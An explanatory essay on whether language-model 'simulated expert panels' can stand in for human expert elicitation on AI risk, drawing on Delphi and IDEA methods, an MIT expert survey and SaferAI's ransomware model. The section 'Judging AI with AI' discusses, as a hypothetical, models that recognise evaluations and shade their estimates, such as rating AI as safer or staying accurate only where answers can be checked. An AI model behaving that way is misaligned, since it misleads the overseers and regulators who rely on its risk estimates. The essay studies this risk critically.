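# Can simulated expert panels replace real expert elicitation on AI risk?

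## How experts are asked about AI risk and how a panel is simulated

Expert elicitation is a set procedure for getting probabilities and other estimates, along with the reasons for them, from people who know a subject. Engineers and scientists use it when a decision depends on a number that nobody can measure, such as the chance of a severe accident at a nuclear plant or how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea by 2100. Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) involves many such numbers, and in the past few years some researchers have begun to ask language models for them. They instruct a model to answer as a malware analyst, then as a former intelligence officer, and so on, and treat the answers as a simulated expert panel.

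People are interested in simulated panels partly because real experts are hard to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk analysis. The participants thought that a meaningful estimate has to come from someone who knows both the field at risk and the state of AI, and that such people are rare. Demand for risk estimates is also growing. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act instructs developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but does not define those methods.

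A risk model splits a danger into parts small enough to estimate. For ransomware, the parts might be the number of criminal groups, the attacks each group attempts in a year, the chance of getting past each line of defence, and the damage when an attack works. The analyst then asks how much each part rises when attackers have access to AI, an increase known as uplift. Many of the parts are latent quantities, meaning no event will ever reveal them. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) contrasts them with ordinary forecasts. An election settles a forecast of its winner, but a single attack, successful or not, reveals very little about how often attackers of a given skill beat a given defence, because either outcome fits a wide range of rates.

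Human panels estimate the parameters of such models more slowly than AI systems change. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round study takes three to four months and that specialists may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. NUREG-1150, the American assessment of severe accidents at five nuclear plants, took several hundred experts and several years to estimate hundreds of parameters.

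### Delphi and IDEA

The standard procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes its purpose as getting the most reliable consensus from a group. A coordinator sends every expert the same questionnaire, and each answers alone. The coordinator then circulates a summary of the answers, without names, and the experts answer again. After two or more rounds, the coordinator reports a statistic of the final answers, such as the median. Anonymity is meant to stop a famous or forceful member from swaying the others.

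Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, found that in most cases answers drew closer together from one round to the next. Experts may converge because somebody pointed out a fact the others had missed, or because people dislike standing apart, and the final spread looks the same either way. Early practice also put pressure on dissenters. In the version Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) describes in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, the coordinator invites anyone whose answer lies outside the middle half of the group to defend or reconsider it. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires.

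A later variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), no longer aims for consensus. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues describe it in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*. Each expert first studies the questions and privately writes down an estimate. For a quantity, experts give four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their percentage confidence that the true value lies between the two bounds. They give the bounds first because people who start with a best guess tend to stay too close to it. For the probability of a single event, they leave out the fourth number, since few people can say how confident they are in a probability.

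The analyst then rescales everyone's interval to one confidence level, usually 80% or 90%, so that the experts can compare like with like. If $B$ is the best guess, $L$ the lowest value, $C$ the expert's stated confidence and $S$ the common level, the new lower bound is

$$B-(B-L)\times\frac{S}{C}$$

and the upper bound follows in the same way. An expert who guesses 40, with bounds of 20 and 80 and a confidence of 60%, ends up with an 80% interval of roughly 13 to 93.

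Next, the experts see each other's estimates under code names and discuss them, with a facilitator asking what could push the number up or down. The discussion is meant to find out where they have read the question differently or know different things. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately.

One extreme answer can distort an average, and the guide gives an example of discussion reducing the distortion. A panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one reef of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one participant answered 0.5 or less, but the remaining answer was so high that the average was 10.16. Only three people changed their estimates after the discussion, yet the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. One example is weak evidence, but Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018)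 tested the protocol more fully in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* and found that pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones and that the discussion round improved them further.

The guide recommends a varied panel of 10 to 20 participants, since seniority and publications don't reliably predict who judges well. It also recommends asking a panel no more than 15 to 20 questions a day. At that pace, a risk model with 300 parameters would take each expert 15 to 20 full days.

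### A real exercise: 272 experts on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest exercises of this kind on AI. The FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a three-round Delphi study in September, October and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. The team could track responses in two of its four recruitment channels, where it invited 826 people and 163 completed the survey. Of the 272 experts, 214 took part in all three rounds.

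The study divides AI risk into 24 categories, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Experts rated only the categories they said they knew, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. For each category, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Between rounds of rating, they saw histograms of the group's answers, other participants' written reasons, and a summary of those reasons.

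Under business as usual, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. For "dangerous capabilities", which covers AI that can deceive, hack or help design weapons, the estimate was 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. With precautions in place, that estimate fell to 12%, and no category fell below 5%.

Those numbers depend a good deal on the question and on who answered it. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a catastrophe that causes 800 million deaths, a much higher threshold than a $100 billion loss. They also concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and that experts may worry most about their own specialities. The ranking of risks also changed with the wording. Overreliance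 on AI came eighth when every participant picked the three risks that concerned them most, but twentieth by rated severity.

Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as summaries of belief. They don't claim that the percentages are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the events happen. This matters to anyone using the study as a benchmark. A simulated panel that reproduced all 24 averages exactly would also reproduce the effects of which experts chose to take part, along with their expertise.

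### Building the simulated panel

Lorenz and Fritz use the Delphi method with language models in every role, including the mediator's. Their procedure for questions about how much AI helps cyberattackers is as follows.

1. The analyst writes the question and gathers the evidence. A typical question is how likely an attacker is to develop working malware with the help of an AI system that can solve a certain test task, given that the attacker would succeed 25% of the time without it.
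2. The analyst writes the personas, short descriptions of a role, a background and a way of thinking. There are five: a defender with ten years in a security operations centre, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat analyst from the intelligence community, and a compliance officer.
3. A program sends the question and the evidence to the base model once for each persona. Each reply contains an estimate, a plausible range and written reasons.
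4. The model, now acting as mediator, summarises the replies: the statistics, the main arguments for a higher or a lower figure, and the points of agreement and disagreement. It leaves out who held which view.
5. Each persona receives the summary and answers again.
6. The program takes the mean or the median of the last round.

Lorenz and Fritz write a single step of this as

$$\hat{q}_j^{(r)}=\mathcal{M}\left(Q,E,\pi_j,F^{(r-1)}\right)$$

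where $\hat{q}_j^{(r)}$ is the estimate of panellist $j$ in round $r$, $\mathcal{M}$ is the base model, $Q$ the question, $E$ the evidence, $\pi_j$ the persona and $F^{(r-1)}$ the mediator's summary of the round before, which is empty at the start. In the first round only $\pi_j$ changes from one panellist to the next. Members of a human panel have read different books and made different mistakes. The simulated panellists share one model and one evidence package, and apart from chance variation in the model's output, a few lines of persona have to supply all the variety.

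Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position*, a review of attempts to simulate human research subjects, that naming a demographic group in a prompt can push a model towards a stereotype of that group. They are writing about age and ethnicity, but job titles seem open to the same problem. Real compliance officers hold varied views about AI, but a compliance officer persona may well give the stereotypical one. However, Jackson and colleagues cite work in which expert personas improved a model's estimates. Both could be true, since a stereotyped persona might still give good estimates.

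The main practical advantage of a simulated panel is that it can be rerun many times. An analyst can remove a piece of evidence to see whether the estimate depended on it, reword an ambiguous question, or run the whole panel again when new data arrive. Human panels won't tolerate much of this repetition. Some teams use both kinds of panel. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, pairs human experts working under IDEA with a simulated Delphi.

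### Silicon samples, digital twins and plain forecasts

Political scientists had earlier tried giving a model an identity and then polling it. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3 short life descriptions of real participants in American surveys and compared its answers with the participants' own. They called the result a silicon sample, a term still used for model-generated survey answers meant to represent a human population.

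A digital twin imitates one particular person. Anthis and colleagues describe the best-known case, in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people from a sample representative of the United States and simulated each one by putting the interview transcript into a model's prompt. The simulations predicted participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The personas on Lorenz and Fritz's panel, such as the compliance officer in the fifth seat, aren't based on real individuals, so nobody can check their answers against a real person's.

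Researchers can also put one question to several base models without personas, so that the variety comes from differences in how companies trained the models. Or they can ask models for their own forecasts instead of having them imitate experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which an ensemble of leading models forecasts the probability of AI catastrophes. The institute presents these figures as the models' forecasts and gives the experts' estimates separately, as a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

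The wording of the prompt can blur the distinction between these designs. A model given "You are a malware analyst; how likely is this?" plays the role of an expert. A model given "What would malware analysts say?" predicts experts' answers, and one given "How likely is this?" makes its own estimate. Anthis and colleagues suggest telling the model to predict as an expert would, without role-playing one, because models trained to please their users may still do so in the role. If a study reports only that it "asked simulated experts", readers can't tell which question the model answered.

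### Three jobs for a panel

People convene panels for different reasons, and each reason brings its own test of success.

People sometimes survey experts to learn what the experts believe, such as how likely AI researchers think AI is to cause human extinction. A simulation of such a survey is correct if it matches what the researchers would say, even if they are mistaken, so the way to check it is to ask them. It should also capture their disagreement. If a tenth of the field expects disaster, reporting only the average would hide that minority and misrepresent the field's views.

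Sometimes the purpose of asking experts is to estimate a quantity rather than to report their opinion. A simulated panel that came closer to the truth than the human experts would then be a success, even if it misrepresented their views. Its accuracy is hard to check when the quantity can't be observed directly, so Lorenz and Fritz use indirect tests, such as whether the panel does well on similar questions with known answers and whether its estimates respond sensibly to changes in the evidence.

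A panel of human experts can also lend a decision legitimacy. Jackson and colleagues note that human expert judgement has an institutional standing that automated estimates may lack even when they are equally accurate. They also worry about circularity, because the model used to estimate the dangers belongs to the same family of systems being assessed. Many of the MIT panellists signed the study as co-authors, so a regulator who doubts the result can argue with them directly. The panellists also said who should be responsible for dealing with each risk, and Saeri and colleagues think their disagreement over this is largely about values. Better estimates would not settle that disagreement, and it is hard to see what standing a simulated persona would have in it.

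A single study can use the same results for several of these jobs. Saeri and colleagues call their percentages summaries of belief, which is reporting. In their discussion, they compare those percentages with the levels of risk that safety regulators tolerate, citing American dam-safety guidelines among others. That comparison makes sense only if the percentages are decent estimates of the risk. They then offer policymakers the collective judgement of hundreds of experts as a guide to priorities. If a simulation replaced the panel, each of these uses would have to be justified separately.

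Lorenz and Fritz's results show that a simulated panel can estimate accurately and still represent expert disagreement poorly. When their panels estimated how often AI agents had succeeded at cybersecurity tasks, which is a matter of record, the two strongest models they tested missed by only about 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. But on a set of ransomware questions, personas running on the same model differed by just 2.4 points in the first round and 0.5 points after reading the mediator's summary. Two panels of human experts answering a related set of questions about malware differed by 16.6 points, even though panel averages ought to vary less than individual answers. Lorenz and Fritz say that the final spread of a simulated panel understates how much disagreement there is.

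In the MIT study, experts disagreed about severity most in the tails. Their typical ratings clustered around "substantial" harm, but they gave very different probabilities to catastrophe. A simulated panel with the right average but too little spread would leave out the views of the experts most and least alarmed about AI.

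## What agreement among simulated experts can show in principle

By the end of their simulated Delphi, the five personas on Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware panel differed by about half a percentage point. Most people would take such close agreement among five human specialists working separately as good evidence that they were right. Whether agreement among the personas is equally good evidence depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

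### Why averaging works, and where it stops

Suppose $k$ panellists estimate the same quantity, each with a typical error of $s = 10$ percentage points. Some guess too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancel in the average. If the errors are independent and no panellist leans systematically high or low, the average's mean squared error, which here equals its variance, is $s^2/k$. Its typical error is the square root of that, which is 4.5 points for five panellists and 1.4 for fifty.

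Now let $r$ be the correlation between the errors of any two panellists. It is 0 if their errors have nothing to do with each other and 1 if they always miss together. The variance of the average then contains $k$ terms of size $s^2$, one per panellist, and $k(k-1)$ terms of size $rs^2$, one for each ordered pair, all divided by $k^2$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x})=s^2\left[r+\frac{1-r}{k}\right]$$

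Adding panellists shrinks $(1-r)/k$ but does nothing to $r$. The effective panel size is the number of independent panellists whose average would have the same variance:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

With $r=0.9$, five experts count as about 1.09 independent experts ($5/4.6$). Fifty count as about 1.11 ($50/45.1$), and no panel can exceed $1/r$, which is also about 1.11. The typical error of the average is 9.6 points with five panellists and 9.5 with fifty. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how a set of dependent sources amounts to a smaller set of independent ones.

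Correlated errors are also hard to detect from the answers alone. An analyst who doesn't know the true value can see only how much the answers differ from each other, and that spread has a variance of about $s^2(1-r)$. In the example, fifty answers would have a standard deviation of about 3 points. The textbook formula for independent answers would then give their average a 95% margin of error of 0.9 points, even though the average typically misses the true value by 9.5 points.

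A bias that all the panellists share is a separate problem. If they all tend to answer $b$ points too high, the expected squared error of the average is $b^2$ plus the variance above, and $b^2$ doesn't depend on $k$. The correlation $r$ doesn't reveal this bias either, because it measures how errors vary around their own average. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found such a bias in three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They overestimated the chance of "yes" by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts still leaves an overestimate of about 11 points.

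There is another way to see how little a close-knit panel gains from averaging. For panellists' estimates $p_j$, their average $\bar{p}$ and the truth $y$, it is always the case that

$$(\bar{p}-y)^2=\frac{1}{k}\sum_j(p_j-y)^2-\frac{1}{k}\sum_j(p_j-\bar{p})^2$$

The squared error of a panel's average answer equals the panellists' average squared error minus the variance of their answers. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to explain which models are worth adding to a forecasting team. If panellists each miss by about 10 points and lie half a point from their average, averaging cuts the squared error only from 100 to 99.75. So if a panel whose members agree this closely is accurate, nearly all of its accuracy comes from the base model.

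Douven (2026) points out in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that the identity can't show that a more diverse crowd will be more accurate, because its terms can't vary independently. Instructing personas to disagree more may just make each of them less accurate.

Running the same personas again is also no substitute for asking more people. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents from the profiles of real participants in the European Social Survey. Answers from repeated runs of the same persona varied only 12% as much as answers from real people with the same profile.

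### How correlated the errors are in practice

Human experts have similar training and read the same journals, so their errors are correlated too. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, analysed 40 panels of experts who had answered questions with known answers. The average correlation between experts in where the truth fell within their stated ranges was 0.39. With that correlation, the formula would reduce a panel of 17, about the average size, to the equivalent of 2.3 independent experts. Kallen and Cooke (2002), in *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, could reject independence in only about half of an earlier set of panels. Those tended to be the panels with the most test questions, so the others may have had too few to reveal dependence.

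Cooke also found that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed. Experts who agreed with their colleagues about the likely range tended to be the better ones in panels that were accurate overall, and the worse ones in inaccurate panels. Someone who doesn't already know whether a panel is accurate therefore learns little from the agreement among its experts.

Several groups have recently measured how correlated language models' errors are. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. On the main dataset, the models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model. Independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have reached about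 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Unanimity carried some information in Kohli's test, since the majority was right on only 63% of the items that split the panel. Some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. This is a problem for simulated panels, which normally require written reasons.

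Better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes they do make overlap more. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in much newer systems. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers more than 90% of the time, but all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

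| Panel | Task | Average error correlation | Members | Effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (Cooke) | Quantities in their own field | 0.39 | 17 | 2.3 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | Relations between sentences | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | Picking the better answer | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | Picking the better answer | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 |
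| GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro (Spiro) | Yes-or-no forecasts | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because the tasks and the definitions of an error differ. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human crowds, but errors on yes-or-no questions include the outcome itself, which nobody could fully foresee, so two forecasters who answer 50% to everything have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, more than the models would, though the annotators weren't experts and the estimate comes from resampling their pooled answers. Cooke's figure for real experts is closer to the models' figures than Spiro's and Kohli's human figures are.

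None of these correlations comes from personas on a single base model, the design that Lorenz and Fritz used. Five personas on one model probably share at least as many errors as models from different companies do, so the 0.9 in the worked example is a plausible guess.

Using several base models should therefore help if their errors differ. In Aitchison and colleagues' tests on 113 forecasting questions, Grok 4 was only the third most accurate of five models, but leaving it out hurt the best team most because its forecasts were less like the others'. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. Hossain and colleagues doubled the effective size of a panel of six leading models, from 1.9 to 3.8, by adding five small open ones. But the mixed panel's majority was right less often than the trio of GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% against 93.3%).

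Majority voting can also discard a correct minority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models in which 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model. The majority answer was correct on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Some of the lone correct answers must have been lucky guesses. Still, a simulated panel on AI risk that reports only its consensus could discard a well-founded warning in the same way, and nobody would notice the mistake without an answer key.

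### When the model has already read the answers

A simulated panel may match a human one because the model was trained on the human panel's results. A model trained on the published MIT study, for instance, could give figures close to the study's expert averages even if it couldn't predict experts' views on a new question. Researchers call this contamination, and it makes agreement with published polls weak evidence that a model can predict what experts think.

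Models can score much higher on questions that resolved before their training data ended. Douven tested 15 models on 208 questions from the prediction market Manifold. GPT-5.2 was right on 78% of the questions that resolved before its cutoff, though there were only 27 of them, and on 51% of those that resolved after it. Across all 208 questions, the small models' pooled forecasts had 36% more error than the large models'. On 94 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, they had 9% more.

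Testing on data released after the training cutoff is the best available precaution, but companies give only approximate cutoff dates, and a model with web access can look up the answers. A model can also do well on a new expert survey by reproducing the previous survey's results, because organisers often repeat questions and opinion in a field may move slowly. A fair test would therefore check whether the simulation predicts the new results more accurately than the most recent published figure does.

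Researchers can also withhold the names of the survey, its organisers or the experts. This removes the easiest cue for recall, but a model can still recognise a questionnaire from distinctive wording or an unusual answer scale, and may identify an expert from a detailed biography. Withholding names also doesn't remove what the model has learned about the field's typical answer from years of news coverage.

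Memorisation tests try to detect exposure directly. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) describes tests that hide part of an item and check whether the model can fill it in, and others that look for unusually uniform answers. Uniformity is a poor clue here, since simulated panels give uniform answers anyway. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) applied a recall test to 37 models, prompting them for the published Lithuanian wording of survey items. The rate of close recall was zero for 22 of them, and several others made up plausible items. This is decent evidence that the models hadn't memorised the questionnaire, but it doesn't show whether the survey's results were in their training data. A model could easily retain a headline percentage from a newspaper without the question behind it.

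Spiro instead flagged a question as possibly leaked if all three models were more than 95% confident and correct. This rule flagged 27% of the questions. Without them, the models' Brier scores (the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) got worse, as one would expect if answers had leaked. But the Metaculus community's score also got worse, from 0.084 to 0.100, even though its members had made their forecasts before the outcomes occurred. So the rule was removing easy questions along with leaked ones. It would also miss a leak that moved a forecast only from 60% to 80%.

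Another option is to write questions that have never appeared anywhere, as *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) recommends for studies of how models judge legal scenarios. Someone then has to ask real people these questions, which is the expense simulation was meant to avoid. Such a study could still be worth the expense if it showed that a method worked across many questions of the same type.

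### Judging AI with AI

Some participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe distrusted simulated experts because the method is new and lacks empirical support, but there was also a strong desire to find out whether it works. The paper lists the validity of simulated experts among its research priorities, and puts comparing base models ahead of comparing prompts.

Its most distinctive objection is that using AI to assess AI is circular. The model may have the same blind spots as the systems it is assessing. And as models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, they may skew their answers, for instance by rating AI as safer than they otherwise would.

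Kim and colleagues' results give some empirical support to the worry about blind spots. When they graded other models against one model's answers, the grading overrated models less accurate than that one, because shared mistakes counted as correct, and underrated more accurate models. Estimating risk is a different task from marking multiple-choice answers, but a base model could underestimate a stronger successor for a similar reason. This seems a minor concern when estimating how many ransomware gangs exist, but a serious one when judging whether an AI system could deceive the people overseeing it.

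Jackson and colleagues raise shading as a possibility but cite no case of it. If it happened, agreement among the simulated experts would not protect against it, because the same model plays all of them and they would share the bias, whether there were five or fifty. Human experts have interests too. Some work for AI companies, and others have built careers on warning about AI. But those interests push them toward different answers, and an organiser can ask about them and balance the panel.

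In response to the circularity objection, the paper recommends rigorous validation, a variety of methods, and hybrid designs that combine automated estimates with human oversight. According to the paper, the objection doesn't justify excluding simulated experts altogether, partly because there are few scalable human alternatives. That scarcity is a good reason to want simulated experts to work, but not evidence that they do. It would be better to argue against a blanket ban question by question, since many parameters of a risk model have little to do with the nature of AI.

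Validation is hardest when there is little outside evidence to calibrate against, as with latent quantities, and Jackson and colleagues say circularity is especially acute in those cases. Good results on checkable questions would reassure people about ordinary errors, but less so about shading, because a model that could identify which answers people were able to check might be accurate on those and distort the rest. One partial remedy in the paper is to compare a risk model's estimates with the results of uplift trials, in which novices attempt a task with an AI system's help. This makes at least some of the unobservable parameters measurable.

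A hybrid panel can add independent information only if the humans commit to their estimates before they see the model's. Otherwise they may adopt its errors, and their agreement with it would be little evidence that the estimates are right. Spiro looked for this influence in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found none beyond the forecasters' general movement towards the truth. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus forecasters are unusually skilled, so it is only weak evidence that a busy official would not be swayed by a simulated panel's report.

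The same caution applies to the paper's advice to build several risk models and gain confidence when they converge. That is sensible if the risk models rest on separate evidence. But if they all take their inputs from simulated experts on one base model, they could converge on that model's mistakes.

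## A ransomware risk model estimated by human and simulated experts

SaferAI, a non-profit, has had a panel of human experts and a simulated Delphi panel estimate the same risk model. Its December 2025 study models nine types of AI-assisted cyberattack, from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state. Human experts worked on only one of the nine, so the two panels can be compared only on that one.

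In the scenario, a criminal group of about ten people with around $1 million in resources carries out a ransomware attack on a small company with 75 to 250 employees. The group gets in through a flaw in a public-facing web application. It copies the company's files and then encrypts the originals, so that it can demand payment both for unlocking them and for keeping them private. It hopes to collect about $100,000.

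### From benchmark scores to dollars

SaferAI calculates the expected damage per year, $R$, as a product:

$$R=N\times A\times P\times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of criminal groups, $A$ the attacks each one attempts in a year, $P$ the chance that an attack succeeds, and $D$ the damage when it does, which includes the ransom and the cost of recovery. $P$ is itself a product, because SaferAI assumes that an attacker has to get through every step:

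$$P=\prod_i P(s_i\mid s_{i-1},B)$$

Each $s_i$ is success at one step, given success at the step before, and $B$ is the benchmark result of the AI system the attackers are using. The panels estimated six steps. SaferAI estimates that, without AI, attackers have a 60% chance of getting in, 50% of running malicious code, 70% of gaining administrator rights, 65% of spreading through the network, 80% of carrying out the encryption and about 30% of getting paid. Together, these give an attack about a 3% chance of success, before counting a few steps that nearly always work.

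The panels estimated how these numbers change when the attackers have AI. SaferAI used two benchmarks to describe how capable the AI is. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that outsiders found and reported to companies for a reward. Panellists assumed that a particular task was the hardest one an AI system could reliably solve, then estimated quantities such as how often criminals with full access to that system would gain administrator rights.

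Members of the same team had tried this on a small scale earlier in the year. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used the IDEA protocol to relate one benchmark, Cybench, to one risk factor. Lorenz and Fritz later took the human baseline for their simulated panels from that pilot.

### Nine people and one language model

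SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the full ransomware model, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had 50 estimates to make, one for each of five benchmark tasks on each of ten parameters (the six steps, the number of groups, the number of attacks, the ransom and the recovery cost). The experts followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) led the online discussion between the two rounds. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, estimating one scenario this way costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

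The simulated panel was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answering as five personas, with the same roles as those on Lorenz and Fritz's panel. There was only one round, because a second had not significantly changed the quality of the estimates in early trials. This is unsurprising, since all five personas run on the same model and so have little new information to exchange.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, the companion paper, gives the prompts for estimating a probability. They work as follows.

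1. A system prompt tells the model that it is a world-class expert in AI and cybersecurity, that it has been overconfident in the past, and which persona it should answer as.
2. An analysis prompt describes one benchmark task. The model lists the skills the task requires, what else an AI system that solved it could probably do, and the simplest problems that would still defeat such a system.
3. An estimation prompt adds the attacker, the target and the step of the attack. The model sets a lowest and a highest plausible success rate, weighs the arguments and picks a number.
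4. The model compares that number with the rate without AI, both as a ratio and as a difference, and may revise it.
5. It returns a best guess, a range, its confidence in the range and a short rationale.

A human cybersecurity expert then checked all the simulated estimates for implausible ones. A separate experiment in the methodology paper gives some idea of how much such a review catches. The team falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the rationales to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three, but called one that had been raised from 50% to 85% "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. A reviewer should catch an absurd estimate, but could easily miss one that is moderately too low.

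### Checks before the comparison

Otter Quarks and colleagues at SaferAI had already run four tests of the simulated estimates, which the methodology paper summarises. In the first, the model read a description of each Cybench task and predicted how long the fastest human team had needed. Its predictions tracked the real times. Only this test had known correct answers to compare the predictions with. But Cybench's creators had published the times in 2024, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

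The second and third tests checked whether the estimates moved in sensible directions. Estimated uplift generally rose with the difficulty of the benchmark task, and the estimates responded coherently when the researchers changed the attacker's skill or the target's defences. Neither test measured whether the estimates were the right size, so a panel whose every estimate was a tenth of the true value would pass both.

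The fourth compared the simulated estimates with those of two groups of human experts. Their trend and reasoning closely matched one group's but not the other's. SaferAI describes the simulated estimates as consistent with those of its more conservative human experts.

The methodology paper also checks the simulated panel's internal consistency. For AI systems with known scores on both Cybench and BountyBench, the panel estimated uplift once from each score. The two estimates were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This suggests that random noise is small, but it doesn't rule out a consistent bias, which could shift both estimates in the same way.

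### Where the two panels differed

In the ransomware scenario, the simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups, were often lower than the human ones, by as much as 70%. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, so a simulated estimate well below their average may still have been close to one expert's estimate.

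The agreement on probabilities is weak evidence that the simulated panel reasons like the human one, because both panels received the same success rates for attackers without AI, and some of those rates were already high. If attackers succeed at a step 80% of the time without AI, AI can raise that by at most 20 percentage points, which leaves the panels little room to differ. A better test would compare the simulated panel with a program that simply repeated the rates it was given, to see which came closer to the human estimates.

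The totals were much further apart than the individual estimates. SaferAI calculated how many times greater the expected damage would be if criminals had the best AI of late 2025, and if they had AI that could solve the hardest tasks in the two benchmarks. In both cases, the human panel's estimates implied a much larger increase than the simulated experts' did, in places more than ten times as large.

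Moderate gaps can compound into a difference of that size because the model multiplies its parameters. In the following example, with invented figures, the simulated panel gives the same chance of success as the human panel but estimates each of the three quantities at half the human panel's value.

| | Human panel | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 400 | 200 |
| Attacks per group per year | 20 | 10 |
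| Chance of success | 5% | 5% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $200 million | $25 million |

Three gaps of 50% cut the total to an eighth. If all three were 70%, the largest gap SaferAI reports, the total would be 37 times smaller. The small differences in probability can matter too. If each of the six steps were 6% less likely to succeed, an attack's overall chance of success would fall by 31%. So a simulated panel's estimates can each look close to a human panel's and still produce a very different total.

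### The missing tails

The simulated experts' answers also differed less from one another than the human experts' did, and they implied a narrower range of outcomes. As the hypothetical AI became more capable, the human experts' combined distribution of total damage developed a longer tail of very bad outcomes. The simulated panel's distribution did not, and it stayed closer to its median.

This affects the average as well as the tail, because of how SaferAI combines its experts' estimates. A computer picks an expert at random, uses that expert's estimates for every parameter, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times. Suppose eight of nine experts think AI changes nothing, while the ninth thinks it multiplies the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage per attack by five each. The ninth expert's total is then 125 times the baseline, which raises the panel's average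 to nearly 15 times the baseline.

Something like this may have happened in the real study. The average of the human panel's distribution was above its middle half, so at least three quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the average. One or two alarmed experts could therefore account for much of the headline increase. They may or may not have been right, but a simulated panel whose members nearly agree has no such outliers.

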